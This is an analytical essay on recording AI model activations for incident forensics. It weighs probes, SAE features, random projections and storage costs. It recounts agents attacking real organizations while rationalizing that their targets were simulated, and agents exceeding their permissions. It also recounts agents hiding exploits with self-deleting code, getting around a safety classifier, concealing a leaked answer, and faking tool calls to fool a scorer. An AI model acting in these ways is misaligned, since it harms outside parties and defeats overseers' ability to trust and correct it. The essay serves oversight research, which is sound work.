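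Resampling made the model's decision to stop less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognized the company and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company with a fictional one, and it always did when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. The original transcript alone would have suggested that the model reliably stops when it recognizes a real victim.

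Anthropic then asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. NLAs showed stable rationalization signals in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal in the comparison answers, in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

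This comparison is better than none, but it doesn't rule out the innocent explanation. A model that stops has no need to argue for continuing, so an NLA that merely summarized the text would also find more "justification" in the answers where the model carried on. Answers that argue sincerely for continuing in a real simulation would be a more useful comparison. Anthropic also doesn't say how many answers were in the comparison group. If it contained only the 15 answers left over from the 225, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no signals even if the true rate were 5%.

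In the original run, NLAs showed a consistent rationalization signal at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real and was coming up with reasons to continue. Otherwise, the activations gave no evidence that it was hiding doubts in its chain of thought. This negative result is weak but useful, and it fits the model's general willingness to discuss the question openly and to admit its bias later.

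### Where activations weren't needed

Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.7 incident uses no activation evidence. The model wrote that it had found a real website with real users, so Anthropic didn't need to look for hidden awareness of this. The model mistakenly assumed it had permission because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

Resampling confirmed that permission mattered more than whether the company was real. With the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 engaged with the site in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced it to about 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. These experiments gave a more useful explanation than a strong "real company" signal in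 the activations would have.

For the fourth incident, Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment, based on the transcript and follow-up questions. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, both before and after attacking outside systems. The broken command is an important part of the explanation, and an ordinary text log was enough to reveal it.

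Activations also contributed little to explaining where Mythos 5's bias came from. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found a likely contributor by comparing training runs. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises meant to teach the model to accept legitimate obstacles, and another without them. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises scored a median of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. Investigators could not have discovered this from the incident's transcript and activations, because neither records how the model was trained.

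### Recorded or recomputed?

Anthropic doesn't state whether it saved any activations during the incidents or recomputed them later. It must have computed the activations for the follow-up answers afterward, since it generated those answers during the investigation. It's less certain how it got the activations for the original runs, but it seems more likely that it recomputed them by running the models on the transcripts, since it still had both. Anthropic discovered the incidents by searching old transcripts, so to have saved activations for them, it would have needed to save activations for a huge number of tests before knowing which ones mattered.

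If Anthropic used replay, the investigation supports keeping complete transcripts and usable models more than it supports building a recorder. Rounding errors in the replay probably wouldn't have affected the results much, since the T-lens percentages are averages over many tokens and the NLA signals had to recur. Anthropic was also ideally placed to use replay because it owned the models, had built the interpretability tools and needed nobody's permission.

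### Concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already used activations to study misbehavior in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as described in its *System Card* (2026), published in April. Researchers chose concepts, including deception and unsafe behavior, and used pairs of contrasting examples to find matching SAE features. They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's highest value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a fictional character behaving deceptively. Researchers reviewed the most worrying groups themselves.

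Anthropic chose most of the concepts in advance and had a baseline for each feature, so this procedure avoids some of the problems of searching through thousands of features after an incident. But it is mainly a way to find transcripts worth reading. A feature in the top 1% may be unusual without being evidence of bad intent, and a long transcript has more chances to reach a high value.

Two cases from employees' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involved apparent cover-ups by early versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file where the code would run with greater privileges. It described the approach as "sneaky" and designed the code to remove itself after running. In a code comment, the model gave a reasonable excuse for the removal, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But as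 the model ran the cleanup, features for strategic manipulation were active, and an activation verbalizer, an early form of the NLA, described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

In the other case, the user had told the model not to look at certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Features related to cheating became active after the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". It wrote that phrase in its reasoning, so a careful reader of the transcript would have detected the concealment without the feature data.

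Internal evidence adds more in the configuration file case, where the transcript contains an innocent reason for the cleanup. But *System Card* describes no matched control for either cover-up. Code that inserts itself into a configuration file and then disappears looks like malware whatever the programmer's motive, and a feature might respond to the code alone. Anthropic could have tested this with harmless scripts that clean up after themselves. If the concealment features stayed inactive on those scripts, their activity during the exploit would be much better evidence.

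In another Claude Code session, a safety classifier had blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, so the model left a way for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active as it wrote this workaround, but the activation verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, but did not show that it thought this was wrong. Features active during the cover-ups should be interpreted with the same caution.

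Anthropic had stronger evidence about destructive actions in general, because it collected many examples and intervened on the activations. In one experiment, researchers steered the model with emotion vectors derived from its activations on stories about characters feeling each emotion. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, the vectors for positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless turns in similar transcripts, a pattern that someone reading only the transcripts would be unlikely to guess.

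The steering experiments also showed that investigators could misread an active feature. In a session where the model searched a computer's memory for credentials, researchers strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", and the model searched less because it refused to continue more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer considered the risky approach. An investigator therefore can't tell from the feature's value alone whether the model was pursuing a dangerous idea or was close to rejecting one.

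### An investigation without activations

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion almost entirely by reading transcripts. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, according to METR, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice to examine fuller data. They spent six days there in total between July 29 and August 16, and answered seven questions agreed in advance.

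They established this way that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. They also found that the agents could already generate the flags for their tasks, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained their flags.

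The agents' chains of thought were unusually informative about this. Many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would help the group. Like the evidence that misled Anthropic in July, this relies on what the models wrote about their own reasons. But Mythos 5's statements excused its actions, while many of the OpenAI agents wrote things that made their actions look worse. People generally find admissions more credible than excuses, and that seems reasonable here, although the agents' claims about wanting to help their peers could still have been rationalizations.

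The larger problem was the length of the transcripts, which forced the investigators to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. Most of these ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and they were often unreliable. A search for faked tool calls identified 96 transcripts but missed some by the agent that had founded the message board. In another case, an AI reader did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with a deceptive description, and a second AI reader then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

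Activations might have helped with the search. A probe for deception or out-of-scope actions could have ranked passages for the investigators to read, much as SAE features did for Mythos Preview, without relying on another model to assess the agents. But this would have required activations from the sealed main model, and the investigators had no spare time in the six days.

The biggest unanswered questions were mostly outside the investigation's scope. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether it belonged to a broader pattern. It also couldn't explain why the agents tried so hard to fake their tool calls but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggested that training might have made them expect scorers to ignore their reasoning. Activations could show whether the agents represented their reasoning as private, but testing METR's suggestion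 would require the training history.

METR has also agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and interviews with employees who may share confidential information. No report had appeared by early December 2026, so nobody outside Anthropic had publicly checked the company's interpretation of the activations.

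The same question about Mythos 5's beliefs has since come up in a different test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had targeted real people or organizations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In this test, unlike in Anthropic's, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access.

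Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside an independent report, found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the behavior severe, partly because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The fake identities are strong evidence that the model was trying to deceive whoever reviewed the code, but they don't show whether it thought those reviewers were real people.

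### Which conclusions depended on internal evidence

Anthropic would almost certainly have withdrawn its July explanation even without looking at activations, because the separate instances of Mythos 5 had recognized the evidence of a real system and resampling had shown that stronger evidence didn't stop the attack. Anthropic's findings about Opus 4.7 and the early version of Opus 4.6 would also have been the same without them, as would everything in METR's report.

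Without NLAs, Anthropic would have had less reason to suspect that Mythos 5 privately doubted its own claims, though the model's contradictory answers would still have raised the possibility. The suggestion that the research model knowingly rationalized its actions depends much more on NLAs. Without them, Anthropic could have shown that the model was biased and later admitted it, but would have had little evidence that the model knew at the time that it was biased.

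Internal evidence made the most difference for Mythos Preview. With only transcripts, Anthropic could not have discovered the effects of the emotion vectors, and it would have had a weaker case that the model's self-deleting code was meant to avoid detection. The model had called its plan "sneaky", but it gave a reason for the cleanup that many programmers would accept.

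## Which signals are worth keeping?

A recorder is most useful when investigators can't replay an incident, so somebody has to choose what to record before the incident happens, without knowing what the investigators will ask.

The choice is mostly between storing summaries and storing raw activations. A summary, such as a probe's score, takes up very little space but is useful only for the question it was designed to address. Raw activations take up thousands of times as much space, but investigators can analyze them years later with tools that didn't exist when the model ran.

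| Signal | What it is | What investigators could learn | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores | One number per token for one property | Whether and where the activations matched that property | Every property without a probe |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each token the model wrote, and of the likeliest alternatives | Whether the model nearly wrote something else | Whatever led the model to those probabilities |
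| Active SAE features | The few features, out of many thousands, that are active for a token | Which concepts stood out, including ones nobody was looking for | Anything the SAE fails to capture |
| Random projections | A short list of random combinations of the activation's numbers | Which activations resemble each other, and what new probes trained on the short lists detect | Weak signals, and tools that need the whole vector, such as NLAs |
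| Residual-stream vectors | The raw activations from one or a few layers | Whatever any present or future tool can find at those layers | Signals that appear only at other layers or tokens |
| KV cache | The keys and values for every token at every layer | What the model might have done next from that exact point, if they can run it | Most existing tools, which use the residual stream |
| Full activations | Everything the model computed | Anything that one run can show | What the model would have done otherwise, unless they can run it |

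### Probe scores

A probe computes its score, s = w·h + b, from a single direction in the activation h, which may have thousands of dimensions. Many different activations produce the same score, so investigators can't recover h from s. Probes that choose among several answers preserve only slightly more information. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that a linear probe choosing among 11 answers uses at most ten directions, in activations with at least 1,024 dimensions.

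Probe scores take little extra compute, though, because the model has already computed the activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. After training on invented conversations, they scored a mean AUROC above 0.91 on other datasets, including medical transcripts and conversations involving tools. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, using roughly a millionth of the compute.

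With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. Such a probe would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically. A recorder can use a lower threshold because a false alarm only uses some storage. The probes detected considerably more when McKenzie and colleagues allowed 20–40% false alarms.

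The probe's mistakes suggest storing more than its final score. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Humor or ethical-sounding language could also lower the score of a harmful request. An investigator might be able to trace such a mistake to a single word using a score for every token, but not using the final score alone. Adding 32 labeled conversations from the intended setting made the probes noticeably better. A company can improve its probe this way after an incident, but it can't apply the improved probe to old scores.

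Google has deployed probes with Gemini, its main AI model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covers user requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests included prompts averaging around 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request hidden in large amounts of computer code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 99% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

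The average fails because the harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose the harmful request takes up 50 of 900,000 tokens, and the probe gives each of those 50 a score of 10 and every other token a score of −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected instead calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one, which would be 10 in this example. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Using the highest single-token score is riskier, since one such design missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

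A company that saved only one average score per conversation would therefore have almost no useful scores for long agent runs, which are among the most likely to need investigating. Saving a score for each token would let investigators change the averaging method later. For an attention probe, the recorder would need to save each token's weight and value for every attention head. The selected Gemini probe has ten heads, so that is 20 numbers per token.

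Google also tested the probe together with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides the clear cases, and Flash judges those with probe scores in an uncertain middle range. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, though the difference was within the margin of error, and cost about a fiftieth as much. A recorder should save the probe's score as well as any verdict from Flash, because a verdict depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they chose their threshold, so less obvious attacks may go unflagged.

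A low score is also weak evidence when someone is trying to avoid detection. When another Gemini model disguised the attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Both the Gemini probe and the high-stakes probe classify the situation the model is in, not what it intends to do. Their scores could help investigators find the right transcript, but would do little to explain why an agent deleted a database.

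### When the right probe doesn't exist yet

In 2026, researchers released a probe for a type of cheating in which Qwen3-8B is asked to write a program that solves a problem, but writes one that just contains the answers to the tests it can see. Qwen3-8B is an open model that anyone can still run, but suppose no one could run it anymore, and a company wanted to know whether a faulty program from before the probe's release was a case of this cheating.

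Saved scores from a cyberattack probe would be useless, because a programming exercise isn't an attack. If the company had saved raw vectors from layer 20 at the end of each program, it could apply the new probe to them right away, and also to vectors from other programs to find out how often the model did this.

If the company had saved SAE features, it would have something in between. An SAE can rebuild an approximation of an activation from its active features:

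ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. One common type keeps only the K strongest features, so a recorder could save K numbers and note which features they belong to. The company could then rebuild the layer-20 vectors and apply the probe to those.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried this with the cheating probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. The probe's margin, which measures how strongly it responds, fell from 3.84 on the raw activations to 1.00 on the rebuilt ones. The other 74% of the margin was in h − ĥ, the part that the SAE failed to capture and a recorder would have discarded. The probe might still detect some cheating from the rebuilt activations, but with much less room for error. Saving h − ĥ as well would solve the problem, but it is as long as the original vector.

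That result came from one probe and one SAE, but larger tests also favor raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations across 113 classification tasks. The SAE probe looked like the best choice on 14 of them, and adding it to the set of methods to choose from slightly lowered average performance. It also gave no overall advantage when there were few training examples, as is likely after an unusual incident.

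Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, but probes trained on activations rebuilt by the SAE were significantly worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. This is a better test for a recorder than the cheating-probe test because the researchers trained new probes on the rebuilt activations instead of applying old ones.

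Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean, well-labeled data and may underestimate how useful SAEs are in practice. The objection is fair for messy real-world tasks, but it doesn't account for the results of Smith and colleagues, who deliberately used unfamiliar attacks, or Kantamneni and colleagues, who also tested mislabeled and unfamiliar data.

SAE features have an advantage when investigators don't know what they are looking for. A probe needs labeled examples of a suspected property, whereas a list of active features might suggest a property that nobody had considered. *Position* (2025) argues that discovering unknown concepts is what SAEs are good for. Smith and colleagues used them to find misleading differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe for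 sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate on SAE features than on raw activations but easier to interpret. Investigators don't need to save the features to get these benefits, though, because they can compute them later from the raw vector and the SAE. If they save only the features, they can't recover the exact vector.

A company that can keep only a summary of each activation could design it to preserve the information needed for the most important questions. Imagine an activation with just two numbers, one that tracks whether a database is protected and one that tracks whether a task is urgent. A summary that blurs the protection number can have the same average error as one that blurs the urgency number, but only the one that blurs urgency is much use for investigating a deletion. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that sparse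 autoencoders (SAEs) can have this problem and trains them to preserve the information needed to answer chosen questions. On artificial data, this cut the median error on those questions by 25% without making the overall reconstruction worse. However, someone still has to choose the questions before the incident.

Anyone who stores SAE features also needs to keep the exact SAE that produced them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can perform similarly without learning the same features, so a log entry such as "feature 142 was active" may be impossible to interpret without the original SAE.

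### Sixty-four numbers per vector

A random projection shortens an activation without trying to identify what matters in it. In the simplest version, each number in the short list is the sum of all the activation's numbers, after randomly flipping some of their signs. If R is the table of signs, with k rows, the short list is

z = Rh/√k.

*LOCKR* (2026) uses 128 numbers per vector and generates the signs from a fixed seed, so the recorder can reproduce the table when needed. According to *Clark Hash* (2026), random projections approximately preserve the distances between vectors and need no training data, but compression methods that learn from representative data can be more accurate.

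Investigators who obtain a new probe later can project its direction, w, with the same table and use the result to estimate w·h. The typical error is about 1/√k times the product of the two vectors' lengths, where k is the number of values in each short list. With k = 64, the error is about 12.5% of that product, so investigators could detect a strong signal but not one where w·h is only 5% of the product. With k = 1,024, the error would be about 3%. Investigators who have labeled examples would probably do better to train a new probe directly on the short lists.

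*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar system for diffusion language models, which produce a rough version of the whole answer and refine it over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. The system keeps data from only the last eight passes. For each pass, it takes the activations at every layer for the last token and up to 16 tokens that have just changed, shortens each vector to 64 numbers and writes them to a file. Another program selects 16 combinations of pass and layer, and a language model uses these, along with the question and answer, to judge whether the answer is wrong.

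The stored numbers raised AUROC by 0.017 to 0.046 over the same kind of judge using only the text, depending on the model and dataset. The gain was useful but small, since the text-only judge already scored 0.81 to 0.89. The gain also depended on which numbers the judge received. In one test, replacing the selected combinations with random ones lowered AUROC from 0.909 to 0.849, slightly below the 0.857 it scored without any stored numbers. The tests used short factual questions, so it is hard to know whether 64 numbers would be enough to reveal, for example, how an agent interpreted a message.

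Another way to get 64 numbers is to keep the directions in which activations vary most, called principal components. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that this changed the AUROC of one type of probe for rhetorical questions by less than 0.01. But rhetorical questions are common. A rare concept might hardly affect the overall variation, and a recorder using this method could then lose it completely. A random projection blurs everything about equally, which seems safer when nobody knows what the investigators will need.

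### Larger records, and a very small one

If the recorder saves the raw residual-stream vector for a token and layer, it doesn't need to save the summaries, because investigators can compute all of them from the vector. The difficulty is choosing which layers and tokens to record. One layer near the middle of the model and one about two-thirds of the way through would be a reasonable compromise, since NLAs revealed different things at each in the hidden-motive audit.

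Recording full activations avoids this choice, but much of the extra data is redundant, because anyone with the weights and one layer's vectors for every token can calculate all the later layers. Without the weights, the extra layers would be more valuable, though most of investigators' tools were designed for the residual stream at particular layers.

The KV cache is better suited to continuing a run than to interpreting it. Investigators could use the cache and the weights to restart a model just before an action, but they could usually get nearly the same result, more slowly, by replaying the transcript. A saved cache, or a hybrid model's running state, would be more useful after an error that replaying the transcript wouldn't reproduce.

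Investigators can use output probabilities to see how close the model came to writing something else. If an agent wrote "delete" when that word had a probability of 51% and "keep" had 48%, they should be cautious about any theory that the deletion was inevitable. But they can learn little from the probabilities about why the model favored one word over the other. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the strongest method that used only the model's outputs had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for their own system.

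Recorded probabilities also let investigators check a replay, which may be a more important use. If the replay assigns nearly the same probability as the original run to every token the model wrote, investigators can be fairly confident that they have the right weights, adapter and settings. If the probabilities suddenly diverge at one token, something about the replay is wrong from that point on. This check requires storing only one number per token.

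### Buffers, triggers and random samples

A recorder doesn't have to save the same data from every run. Schacht's proposal in the COAI essay has four levels of detail:

| Level | What the recorder saves | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run ID, input hash, model version and results of automatic checks | Basic operating record |
| 1 | SAE features, or the overall size of the activations at each layer | Detecting changes in the model's behavior |
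| 2 | Averages, variances or principal components of the residual stream | Detecting anomalies |
| 3 | Complete activations for selected intervals | Investigating incidents |

When a check detects a possible problem, the recorder switches to level 3 for the next N steps. If the check triggers only when an agent sends the command to delete a database, the recorder will save detailed activations from the steps after the command, but only a summary of the activations from when the agent decided to send it.

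A rolling buffer, like the one in a car's event data recorder, would fix this by letting a trigger save detailed data from before it went off. The essay mentions buffering as something its design would need, but doesn't explain how it would work with the trigger. A few seconds are enough for a car, but Claude Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI plan hundreds of actions before it published the malicious package. A buffer covering the last 50 actions would have contained the upload but not the original decision. For AI agents, it therefore makes more sense to keep data from the whole run until the run ends, and preferably for some days afterward.

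The recorder also has to track which customer's request produced each activation. Servers rearrange the requests in a batch at every step, so the same row of activations may belong to different customers from one step to the next. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes on live models, deals with this problem. It supports probes that can stop a response and probes that run separately without delaying it. A recorder could use the second approach because it doesn't need to intervene.

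More fundamentally, triggers miss incidents nobody anticipated. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes leave "blind spots" when their designers overlook a relevant concept. A recorder that relied on probes would save the most data about problems the company already knew how to detect, and the least about surprises. It could also mislead the company about how common those known problems were. If Google had used the simple averaging probe as its trigger, it would have saved about 1% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, and might have concluded that such attacks hardly ever happened.

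Triggers based on actions are less vulnerable to this because they don't rely on a theory of the model's internal state. A recorder could save the buffer whenever an agent deletes data, spends money, publishes software or uses a password, whatever the probes show. People should also be able to save it by hand after a complaint. Still, an agent can cause harm through actions that look routine, and it may be months before anyone complains.

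The best protection against bad guesses is to save some runs at random. If a company records a fraction p of its runs, the chance of capturing at least one of n similar incidents is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 1% random sample has only a 1% chance of including any single incident, so it is nearly useless for explaining a particular disaster. But if the same kind of incident happens 100 times, the chance of having at least one example is 63%, and after 300 times it is 95%. Attackers also can't avoid the random sample by learning what sets off the triggers.

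Random samples also provide the ordinary cases that investigators need for comparison, which a collection of only suspicious runs would lack. For example, a company could use a random sample of exercises that really were simulated to supply the control missing from Anthropic's NLA results on Mythos 5, even after retiring the model.

### A minimum set

A reasonable minimum for a company that runs AI agents would be:

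- For every run, everything needed for a replay (the exact tokens, model version, settings and any router choices), plus the logs of other components that Ezell and colleagues recommend.
- For every token the model writes, its probability. If the company already uses probes, it should save their scores for each token, along with a copy of each probe.
- For a random 1% of runs, raw residual-stream vectors from two layers, one near the middle of the network and one about two-thirds of the way through. The recorder should save them at the end of each instruction and tool result, and just before each action.
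- For all other runs, the same vectors in a buffer that lasts until several days after the run ends. Serious actions, high probe scores and requests from staff should all be able to save them permanently.

The text comes first because investigators will use it in every case. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for AI forensics, notes that records of how people used a system may be the only evidence left when investigators can't access the model. The set leaves out SAE features and random projections because investigators can compute both from the vectors. If the buffer is too expensive, random projections would be the best replacement for it, since they don't require anyone to guess which concepts will matter. The KV cache and full activations would add too little in most cases to justify their size.

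The 1% is a guess, and the choice of layers and tokens is the least certain part of the list, since a signal could easily be at other layers or tokens. A company could test the list on past incidents it can still replay. It would compute all the activations, discard those the recorder would not have saved, and check whether investigators still reach the same conclusions. Anthropic could already do this with the Mythos 5 run.

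## How much would recording cost?

The space an activation record takes up depends on how many layers the recorder saves, how many numbers each layer's vector contains (its width) and how many bytes each number needs:

bytes per token = layers saved × width × bytes per number.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers per token, and each number normally takes two bytes. Saving one layer's output therefore takes 8,192 bytes (8 KiB) per token, and saving all 36 takes 288 KiB. The token itself needs only about three bytes, which can identify any entry in a vocabulary of up to 16 million. Saving even one layer thus takes about 2,700 times as much space as saving the text.

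*Cache the Encoder Within* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's KV cache takes 144 KiB per token. This is half the size of the full residual stream because groups of attention heads share their keys and values, so each layer stores only 2,048 numbers per token.

The same paper shows how to shrink a saved layer. The method divides each vector into groups of 64 numbers, rounds every number to one of 16 evenly spaced levels, and records each group's smallest value and the size of the step between levels. Each rounded number takes four bits, so with the two values recorded per group, one layer takes 2.25 KiB per token instead of 8. When a modified Qwen3-8B answered questions about documents from these compressed vectors, its average score on each of five benchmarks stayed within one point of the 16-bit version's. But on one set of 100 questions, only 34 of its answers matched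 the 16-bit version's word for word. Most of the information survives, but the test measured only answers, so it doesn't show that a probe or an NLA would work as well on the compressed vectors.

The table gives the size of each record for Qwen3-8B and for a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B. It also gives the total for one long agent run of 5 million tokens.

| What the recorder saves | Qwen3-8B, per token | Qwen3-8B, whole run | 80-layer model, per token | 80-layer model, whole run |
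|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token | 3 bytes | 15 MB | 3 bytes | 15 MB |
| One layer, 4-bit | 2.25 KiB | 12 GB | 4.5 KiB | 23 GB |
| One layer, 16-bit | 8 KiB | 41 GB | 16 KiB | 82 GB |
| KV cache | 144 KiB | 737 GB | 320 KiB | 1.6 TB |
| Residual stream, all layers | 288 KiB | 1.5 TB | 1,280 KiB (1.3 MB) | 6.6 TB |

These totals count each token once. Agent software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a usage report may count the same text hundreds of times. The activations for that text stay the same apart from rounding, so the recorder needs only one copy.

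The KV cache figures don't apply to hybrid models, which keep a running state in place of some of the cache. To rebuild that state exactly from any point, a server could save the input to every layer that updates it. Liu and colleagues, who built the server that approximates these states, calculate that saving these inputs would take 120 to 480 KiB per token for three models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

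### The storage bill

Suppose a company's internal agents complete 1,000 of these long runs a day, or 5 billion tokens, on the 80-layer model. Jon Toor of the storage company Cloudian lists Amazon's 2026 prices for ordinary cloud storage as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes, falling to $0.021 above 500 terabytes. The next table uses $0.021 throughout, so it understates the smallest bills by up to 9%.

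Amazon's cheapest archive costs about a twentieth as much, at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, but retrieving data can take two days and Amazon charges for at least 180 days of storage. It therefore suits a six-month record better than a 30-day one. The table shows the monthly charge once the company has stored the full 30 days or six months of data.

| Signal, saved for every token | Data per day | 30 days, ordinary storage | Six months, ordinary storage | Six months, archive |
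|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token | 15 GB | $9 | $57 | $3 |
| One probe score or output probability | 10 GB | $6 | $38 | $2 |
| Weights and values from a ten-head attention probe | 200 GB | $126 | $756 | $36 |
| Random projection to 64 numbers, one layer | 640 GB | $403 | $2,400 | $114 |
| 100 active SAE features, one layer | 2.5 TB | $1,600 | $9,500 | $446 |
| Residual stream, one layer, 4-bit | 23 TB | $14,500 | $87,000 | $4,100 |
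| Residual stream, one layer, 16-bit | 82 TB | $52,000 | $310,000 | $14,600 |
| KV cache | 1.6 PB | $1.0 million | $6.2 million | $292,000 |
| Residual stream, all layers, 16-bit | 6.6 PB | $4.1 million | $24.8 million | $1.2 million |

The SAE row assumes three bytes to identify each feature and two for its strength. The last row covers only the residual stream. Saving everything the model computes would take several times more storage. The bills exclude taxes, per-request charges and fees for moving data out of Amazon's network.

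The company could keep one full layer of every run for six months in the archive for $14,600 a month, less than a third of the price of keeping it for 30 days in ordinary storage. The main drawback is the cost of retrieval. Rojas (2026), in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month*, warns that retrieving data can cost 20 times as much as storing it for a month. Retrieving one run of 82 gigabytes at $0.02 per gigabyte would cost only $1.64. Retrieving the whole six months at that rate would cost about $295,000, or $37,000 at Amazon's slowest and cheapest setting.

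A large public service might process a trillion tokens a day, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. That is 200 times the company's traffic, and storage costs grow in proportion to traffic. Recording one layer would produce 16 petabytes a day and cost about $10 million a month if the data were kept for 30 days. Recording all 80 layers would produce 1.3 exabytes (1.3 million terabytes) a day and cost more than $800 million a month. The text would take up three terabytes a day and cost about $1,900 a month.

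For comparison, Google DeepMind saved one of the largest known collections of activations to train SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that the collection took up about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes). The formula supports this figure. The paper reports about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, and the formula gives 104 tebibytes (8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes). Google DeepMind repeated this at three points in every layer of two models and added some data from a third. Its *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, involved storing about 110 petabytes. A public service saving every layer would produce as much data as the first project in 25 minutes and as much as the second in two hours.

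Storage may also become more expensive. *The Rise In Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard drives and solid-state drives have both doubled in price because AI data centers need so many of them. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the storage company NetApp raised its prices for hard-drive systems by up to 40% at the end of October 2026. As of mid-September, Amazon had not raised its list prices. Even if those prices doubled, the choice of signal would affect the cost much more, since the most expensive row in the table costs over 600,000 times as much as the cheapest.

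### Getting the data off the GPU

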